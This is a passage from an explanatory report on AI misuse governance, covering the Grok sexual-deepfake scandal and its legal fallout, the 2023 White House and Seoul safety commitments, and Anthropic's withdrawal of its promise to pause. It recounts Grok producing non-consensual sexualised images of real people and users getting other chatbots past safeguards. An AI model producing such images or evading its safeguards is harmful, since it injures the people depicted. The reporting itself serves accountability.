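Here *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ the market's, while *α* and *β* are estimated from the share's behaviour before the news. As a rough illustration, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell by about 7.7% on 8 February 2023, taking roughly $100 billion off the company's value, after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for its Bard chatbot. The American market fell by about 1.1% that day, so if *α* is 0 and *β* is 1, the abnormal return was about −6.6%. One day's trading in one share is weak evidence, and investors were also worried about Microsoft's new search engine. Still, the mistake clearly mattered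 to investors because it suggested that Google's product was worse than its rival's. Grok's images, by contrast, showed that the product did what many of its users wanted. The same calculation isn't possible for xAI, which had no public share price in January 2026.

### Publicity or the law

xAI gave little sign of minding the coverage. It answered journalists' questions with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies". It did change the product, though, and the dates fit legal pressure fairly well. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January with a deadline of 9 January, and the first restriction arrived just before the deadline passed. The second came two days after Ofcom opened its formal investigation.

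It is hard to separate the effect of bad publicity from that of regulation using the dates alone, because press coverage worsened over the same nine days and regulators acted largely in response to it. Two countries had also blocked Grok by then, which was a commercial loss as well as a legal measure. Bad publicity may have worked mainly by alerting people with the power to act.

Conger and colleagues report that in January X barred everyone from asking Grok's public account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that, for Grok's image tool more generally, X promised to stop the "undressing" only where it was illegal. The separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom had said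 British law limited what it could do about standalone chatbots. So X imposed the broadest limit where the public could see the images, a narrower one where the law applied, and at first none where neither pressure was strong. Engineering convenience might explain some of this pattern, but embarrassment and law each seem to have had some effect.

A less famous episode better separates the effect of regulation from that of publicity. During its investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts with no proof of age could reach pornography on X under certain conditions. The flaw was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and few people outside the regulator can have known about it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it. A regulator with the power to fine therefore got a quick repair with almost no publicity. The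 repair was probably cheap, however, and X may resist more when a change would lose it users.

Regulators have been much slower to impose penalties. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but by mid-October, nine months into the case, it had not issued even a provisional finding. It had narrowed the investigation to illegal content, pausing its work on the duties to protect children, and hoped to publish an update before the end of the year. Vergnolle treats the European Commission's case as still undecided in early December. She found that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports under European law, and that X had rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Europe's new ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that same week, and she asks whether regulators should be adding rules before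 enforcing the old ones. Canada's privacy commissioner had already found in June that Grok's image features broke Canadian law.

In the United States, Baltimore filed consumer-protection claims in March (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, arguing that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). Virginia's law allows up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon's up to $25,000, so the total depends on how the courts count violations. At Oregon's maximum, 100 violations would cost $2.5 million and 10,000 would cost $250 million, which is little more than 1% of what xAI raised in January.

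Private plaintiffs are also still filing claims. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes a suit filed on 18 November by the founder of a website for Muslim women, who says that Grok removed her hijab in pictures posted under her photograph. She alleges that X responded to her complaint by hiding the images from her but leaving them visible to others. A proposed class action described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* alleges that xAI used abusive images to train Grok further. No court has ruled on these allegations.

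xAI blames its users. It says that it forbids such images, tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and works with the police (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The lawsuit may well be justified, but it does not explain why Grok made such images for so many other users.

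### Why brand risk differs between companies

A similar scandal would probably have hurt Anthropic or Microsoft much more, because both sell largely to businesses, which have their own reputations to protect. Most people who used Grok on X were consumers, and those who asked for the images got what they wanted. The victims were often ordinary X users too, and some may have left or locked their accounts, but each had little influence as a customer.

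Permissiveness was also part of xAI's product. The company advertised a "spicy mode", and Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films. This makes the safeguard harder to build, because the filter must distinguish real people from imaginary ones as well as recognise nudity. Internal documents that Vergnolle cites suggest, if accurate, that xAI did not staff for this harder task, with two or three people working on preventing major harms for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users.

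Virginia's attorney general alleges that Musk saw a chance to win users for a "lagging product" while the rest of the industry was growing worried about sexual images, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). He argues in his complaint that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Both are accusations by people trying to build a case. Even if nobody planned the scandal, a company that is behind its rivals has more to gain from attention and less reputation to lose.

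In the invented example of a visible scandal, a safeguard saved the company $90 million a year by making a $200 million loss less likely. If the same safeguard also drove away customers worth $150 million a year in profit, it would leave the company $60 million a year worse off, before counting the cost of building it, even though the harm to the public would be unchanged.

Ownership also matters because Musk did not have to persuade a sceptical board or many outside shareholders that the scandal was tolerable, and his other businesses could carry xAI through a bad year. But SpaceX's takeover of xAI has a drawback for him, because Virginia and Oregon have named SpaceX itself as a defendant, and it has far more to lose than a standalone chatbot company.

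Other developers' behaviour is the best evidence that brand risk does restrain most companies. Google and OpenAI kept stricter rules on sexual images of real people throughout, without a scandal of this size. Microsoft tightened its image generator in January 2024 after sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. These companies also had to consider lawyers, staff and app stores, so reputation may not have been the only reason. Their safeguards sometimes failed too, and in 2025 users got both Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. But neither company put such a tool under every photograph on a social network or marketed it as "spicy". Their restraint probably made Grok's permissiveness more valuable, since people whom the other chatbots refused could easily turn to Grok.

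## The 2023 White House commitments and how many were kept

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies, including most of xAI's American rivals but not xAI, made the same eight AI safety commitments to the White House. Outsiders can therefore compare what each company did afterwards.

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

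The first promise in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is the most relevant to misuse. Companies promise to have both their own staff and outside experts carry out *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The testers should examine whether a model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws. They should also examine what the model can do with other tools, whether it can copy itself, and whether it is biased.

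Two more promises relate to misuse. Companies would protect the parameters of unreleased models from hackers and dishonest employees, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The remaining five cover sharing information, labelling AI-generated audio and images, reporting publicly on new models, studying risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The text of the commitments gives companies considerable discretion. It covers only models more powerful than the signatory's own best model at the time, so a company could release a weaker one untested and still comply. It doesn't specify how much red-teaming is enough. It also assigns nobody to check compliance, and the White House neither created a way to monitor the companies nor asked them to report on their progress.

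### What the companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani checked whether the companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the text, and applied them to all sixteen companies, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

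Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. For example, companies had promised to protect children without saying what that would involve.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

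| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team new models | 3 | 35% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect the parameters of unreleased models | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on new models | 7 | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 4 | 55% |
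| Use AI on major problems and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

The figure for labelling is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models satisfied the promise automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still the best result in the table.

Seven companies could show that their own staff had red-teamed their models, and eight could show that outsiders had. Six could show neither. Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented tests covering every kind of risk on the list. This last indicator is strict, since a company that tested thoroughly for biological and cyber risks but not for self-copying would get no credit.

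All sixteen companies published what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five published safety evaluations, although the same commitment covers both. A list of abilities helps sell a model, while a safety evaluation may put customers off.

The scores are generous in some ways. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other behaviour worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But the researchers did not accept every claim companies made. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but got no credit because it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

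### Silence about the most valuable asset

Protection of parameters had the lowest average score, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper is inconsistent about one of them, Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed table. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero and the average was 23%, still the lowest of the eight commitments.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the promise to report on new models, the companies had not agreed to publish proof of anything. A company with excellent security might not disclose the details, to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

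Silence is an especially plausible explanation here, because companies have a commercial reason to guard their parameters. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying its developer. The White House text describes them as "core intellectual property" and calls for the kind of protection that companies give their most valuable trade secrets. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the government's announcement in a database of AI policy documents, reports that leading developers had asked the White House for a meeting on cybersecurity that year. It would be surprising if ten or eleven companies had taken no precautions at all.

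The result therefore shows how hard it is to check a promise from public documents, but it is weak evidence of how secure the parameters were. If outsiders cannot tell whether companies kept the promise that best served the companies' own interests, they are unlikely to be able to judge the promises that mainly benefit other people.

Security is also a poor reason for saying nothing, because general statements about safeguards are unlikely to help a thief much. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that they kept models in a restricted research environment.

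A company's self-interest also does not guarantee enough security, because if someone stole a model, removed its safeguards and used it for attacks, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The public therefore needs to know how strong the protection is, which a yes-or-no indicator cannot show.

### Did the promises change anything?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. These averages alone don't show that joining the Forum or committing early makes companies behave better.

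These are almost the same finding because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the September group, so there is no sign that signing early helped by itself, though one company is weak evidence. Forum membership also raised scores directly because it was the main way to earn one of the points for sharing information. That point accounts for about 3 percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members.

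A larger problem is that the study has no scores from before the companies signed, and none for companies that never did. The Forum's members are leading developers under heavy scrutiny, and might have published much of the same material anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that officials negotiated the commitments with company executives. The first signatories may therefore have steered the list towards things they already did.

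To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to measure how much signatories changed after July 2023 and subtract the change at similar companies that did not sign. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler method: each company would report what it had done about each promise six months after signing. These reports could also show which actions the company would not have taken otherwise. Anthropic already keeps a public page that lists its commitments alongside the actions it has taken.

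### A promise with a deadline

The British and South Korean governments obtained a promise that was easier to check at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Sixteen companies, about half of them also White House signatories, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each framework would define what level of risk was intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. Four more companies joined later.

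This promise seems to have had some effect. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from the French summit in February 2025 that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had published frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. The deadline was probably part of the reason, since several companies published the same kind of document just before it. This timing is better evidence that pledges can work than the high scores of the Forum's members.

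But The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, judged that month that most of the original signatories had not fully met the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had published something (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

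Companies have also released models without safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. The White House text promises a report on every significant new model within its scope but sets no date, so Google could argue that it had kept its promise. OpenAI's case is weaker because the version it signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than those then available, such as GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4.

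### How much companies disclosed by 2026

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies from A to F on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The overall grades also cover military work and plans for controlling superhuman AI, so the table includes the three categories closest to the earlier promises.

| Company | Overall | Testing for risks | Safety framework | Sharing information | Promise made at Seoul |
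|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ | Framework published |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B− | Framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B− | Framework published |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ | Framework published |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | F | D− | D | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | D | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | D− | D | D | Framework published |
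| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D− | No framework |

The top four are also the only companies in the table that signed the White House commitments. Again, this may show only which companies sign. But Alibaba, which signed neither pledge, scored higher than Mistral and xAI, which both signed the Seoul pledge. More than a year after the Seoul deadline, Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework.

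The institute could not assess what companies spend on protecting their model parameters, because they rarely disclose it. The gap that Wang and colleagues found at the end of 2024 therefore remained eighteen months later. None of the companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the Index assessed, although Anthropic had run one on Claude Opus 4 the year before. Almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for some time.

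Employees can sometimes reveal what a company does not, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies. The Index otherwise depends heavily on the companies' own accounts, which the institute has to assume are truthful.

The grades also depend on judgement, since the reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, since their customers can add their own safety controls. This may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the document it promised.

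The Future of Life Institute hopes that publishing the grades will put reputational pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey it sends to companies was already affecting their internal discussions. Five of the nine companies answered it this time. xAI, which had answered before, did not, and its response to the Grok scandal had already suggested that it was not very sensitive to bad publicity.

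Five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, so some of the improvement may be a response to law.

### Marking their own work, and what a court might do

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the arrangement is circular, because developers decide what safety means, test themselves against their own standards and interpret the results. The paper divides accountability into three parts. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, an independent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Wang and colleagues and the Index provide a little of that visibility, using whatever the companies choose to publish. But nobody can require Mistral to explain its missing framework or fine it for the delay.

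Wildeford replies that a promise can matter in court even if it is not legally binding. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer for negligence, the hospital must show that the developer did not take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Courts often look at what similar companies do to decide what care was reasonable. If most developers test their models for hacking ability before release and this one did not, the hospital has a strong argument. The norm could then count even against a developer that never made the promise.

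Wildeford bases this on an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who list failure to guard against malicious use as one situation in which a developer might be liable. A practice has to be common for this purpose, but it doesn't have to be universal. Voluntary commitments can make it common, and the White House accord of September 2026 might also help.

A lot would depend on which companies the court considered similar. In the 2024 scores, all six Forum members documented red-teaming by their own staff, compared with one of the other ten signatories. A judge would therefore see a clear norm when comparing a frontier developer with the Forum's members, but a minority practice when looking at all sixteen companies.

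The argument is reasonable but limited. Wildeford cites no case in which a court has used an AI pledge this way. A pledge would help show only what reasonable care meant, and it would still be hard to trace an attack and divide the blame. Vague wording would also help the developer, which could say it had done some red-teaming and that nobody had specified how much.

Norms can also weaken. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018, after staff protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition as one reason. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. If leading developers lower their standards together, a court that looks to common practice may expect less of each. The prospect of lawsuits may encourage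 this, because a company that expects a court to read its promises has a reason to make fewer.

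## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was withdrawn

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, mainly because it did not want to be bound by it while rivals kept developing their models. Because Anthropic explained the decision at unusual length, the case shows fairly clearly how competition can lead a company to abandon a promise it is free to change.

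### What Anthropic promised

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as conditional commitments. Under these, a model that passed a stated threshold of ability needed a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The filters Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 belonged to level 3.

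Anthropic promised to pause if a model was ready before its safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes the central sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. Scaling means training larger models with more computing power. If a model could help a novice make a toxin, for example, Anthropic would have to withhold it from customers until the filters worked.

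Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. It thought one company might never be able to put some of the later safeguards in place alone, such as preventing misuse by governments. It hoped that by the time it needed these safeguards, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help.

Anthropic intended the policy to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, so that its own busy teams would finish them. It also hoped to start Amodei's "race to the top", in which rivals would copy the policy and compete on safety.

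### How far rivals followed

Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months, and that some companies later built filters against biological weapons requests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies with frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since drawn on these frameworks.

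Many companies also published frameworks because they had promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. OpenAI's first framework is better evidence for a race to the top because it came out in December 2023, before the summit, while Google DeepMind's came out in the same month as the summit.

Publishing a framework also costs a company much less than following one when a model is ready to sell. The race to the top therefore succeeded most clearly in getting companies to publish frameworks and adopt filters that had become fairly cheap. It was less successful with promises to pause, and Anthropic was not the only leading developer to weaken its own.

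Amodei acknowledges another difficulty with the strategy. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example leads its rivals to build more powerful models faster as well as to improve their safeguards. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safeguards are far from adequate.

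### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic had already loosened some of the policy's details. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, it narrowed the level 3 security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that outsiders were more likely to misuse one by getting around its filters. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic changed the first requirement after missing it and the second shortly before it would apply.

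Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite. The table, based partly on Williams and Freund, compares it with the versions just before it.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or release | No general duty to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required at level 3 | Anthropic keeps or improves them, whatever rivals do |
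| Protecting model parameters from state-backed thieves | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Hacking abilities | Under assessment, with no formal threshold | Not mentioned |
| Future work on safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |
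| Outside review | Some expert advice | A public review, required only in narrow circumstances |

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic withdrew promises about future safeguards, including some that would have been much more expensive, but did not lower any safeguard it was already using. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to maintain the protections it still promises.

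The new policy removed hacking, a striking change for misuse. Six weeks later, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. None of the policy's thresholds concerned hacking, so the document meant to govern the company's most serious risks did not cover one of its most costly safeguards of 2026. A framework can therefore be a poor guide to what a company will do, which may be more or less than the framework requires.

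The additions are mostly about openness. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on. One is to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic may change these goals, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it cannot meet them. In the risk reports, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If part of the explanation is that rivals' models are just as dangerous, Anthropic must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and its board and independent trust must approve the report.

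Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has also removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A model could be very useful to a bioterrorist without meeting the first condition.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Two of the changes affect how well outsiders or staff can check the company. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), however, requires the company to show the full risk reports to only 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew, but fewer employees can now tell whether it has hidden something important.

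### Promises that depend on rivals

The old promise to pause also had exceptions. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 exception was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

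Appendix A of version 3.0 replaced this clause with three promises:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay the model until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- If every rival with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their safeguards, and delay its own model until it does.
- If one rival finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

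Competition is most likely to produce a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not, and that situation triggers no duty to delay. The promise to match careful rivals is especially weak because a single careless rival cancels it. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, all five would meet that standard only about a third of the time. Both duties to delay apply only to models that could transform AI research, so neither would require Anthropic to delay a less capable model with inadequate filters against hackers.

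Other developers had made their safeguards depend partly on competitors' behavior before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Such a clause limits how far standards can fall after one careless release, but if two companies each promised to stay just ahead of a third, both would still end up close to the third company's level.

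Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was closer to Anthropic's new policy. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and stated that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's framework from the same month had a similar effect without naming competitors. Its criterion was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta could give a model a lower risk rating if people could already get the same help elsewhere.

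The starting point of such a clause matters as much as its conditions. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from more modest ones and adds to them if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two evenly matched developers both follow the old rule. Each starts with strict safeguards, sees that the other has them too, and has no reason to relax. If both follow the new rule instead, each starts with modest safeguards, sees the other doing the same, and has no duty to do more, even though their abilities and the competition between them are unchanged.

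The old rule is less stable than this suggests, because one careless developer, or a false rumour of one, could release everyone else from it. But it at least gives careful companies a chance to stay careful together.

### When pausing alone helps

Anthropic argues mainly that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do collectively. If it paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising a report in TIME, reports that Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

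Whether a pause by one company reduces misuse depends mainly on what attackers could use instead. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to carry out an attack with the best model they can get. With Anthropic's new model, whose safeguards are unfinished, 2% would succeed, compared with 0.5% using the models already on sale. Holding back the new model would therefore prevent 15 successful attacks a year. If rivals caught up in three months, it would prevent about four in total, plus any that Anthropic stopped by using the time to finish its safeguards.

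If a rival already sells an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, attackers succeed 2% of the time whether or not the developer pauses, and the pause mostly moves customers to the rival. If the rival's safeguards are even weaker, so that attackers succeed 3% of the time, a pause could raise their success rate by sending them there. But attackers who compare models would have chosen the rival's anyway, so the pause wouldn't affect them.

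A pause by one company therefore helps most when that company is ahead, the pause is long enough to fix the problem, and other people can use the time. The restricted release of Mythos Preview met these conditions fairly well, since Anthropic seemed to be ahead and defenders used the time to repair software. The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay when it is ahead, but only for models that could transform AI research.

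Anthropic's claim that pausing could make the world less safe relies more on indirect effects. Ordinary customers would take their money to a less careful developer, and a company without a leading model might have less influence on governments and other companies. These effects seem real but are hard to measure, and a company that profits from continuing has an obvious reason to overestimate them. They also depend on the length of the pause. Pausing for a few weeks would probably not make Anthropic irrelevant, but pausing until it could stop the most capable government hackers might take years. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND calls the highest standard of security "currently not possible".

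Every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them stops. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem, and has proposed an international mechanism to slow or pause development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that it wanted the leading developers to take part and to be able to prove that they had slowed down. But Williams and Freund think a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should have campaigned harder for it. They also think a pause might have started such a campaign, because it would have been a more convincing warning than any report.

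Anthropic doubts that a pause would have persuaded many people, because it cannot show clearly when a model has become dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This uncertainty is a good reason not to expect one dramatic moment when a model crosses a threshold, but a weaker reason to drop the promise, since the earlier policy required protection whenever Anthropic could not rule out the danger.

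### Was it ever a constraint?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke an important promise, even though it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He cites Oliver Habryka, a critic who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When another critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, an employee publicly accused him of not having read it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that the company and many of its staff showed poor judgement in making the commitments sound much firmer than they were.

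Anthropic benefited from this impression before it had to give up much to keep the promise. Thomas thinks the policy helped somewhat to recruit people who cared about safety, though less than talk of not pushing AI's abilities forward did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic also used the policy to dismiss critics and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas disputes part of this, saying the company wanted lawmakers to copy the commitments. If the critics are even partly right, a company can gain staff and goodwill from a promise for years, then drop it when keeping it would require a large sacrifice.

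The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not passed the policy's threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. However, Thomas says that staff were already discussing a similar policy in January 2025, so Anthropic did not invent the change to get one model past a test.

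Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says that with one exception he cannot recall an AI company keeping a promise to do something expensive for safety when the time came to do it. This is slightly too harsh on Anthropic. The company credits the policy with making it build better filters against weapons requests, and those filters cost it money and annoyed some customers. Anthropic also says that it could apply its level 3 safeguards unilaterally "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The policy seems to have constrained Anthropic when the costs were moderate, but it did not hold when the company faced the prospect of costs high enough to threaten its position among competitors.

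Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic would probably never have paused for long, and that it was better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not fulfil. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that its models were dangerous, because admitting the danger could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report a high risk without having to stop, which should make its reports more honest but also makes them less consequential.

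Even Habryka agrees that Anthropic could not have followed the old policy and was right to abandon it, but he insists that people should hold the company responsible for breaking its word. Mowshowitz prefers an open withdrawal to a quiet breach just before a launch.

The new policy is easier to check in some respects. Anyone can see whether Anthropic published a risk report within six months, whereas outsiders could seldom tell whether its safeguards were good enough to make a pause unnecessary. But Anthropic could meet the deadline with a poor report, and it still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove. Chris Painter of METR likes the emphasis on open reporting but worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises so gradually that no single moment causes alarm.

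Williams and Freund are also concerned that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to justify weakening their own promises without publishing anything in return. Anthropic's example, which others had followed before, would then lower standards instead of raising them.

### A delay without a promise

In April 2026, Anthropic added a clarification that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In Version 3.4, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so even where Appendix A did not require it. It used that freedom in November, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large collection of text and other data. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay that disclosed Anthropic's pause on releases.

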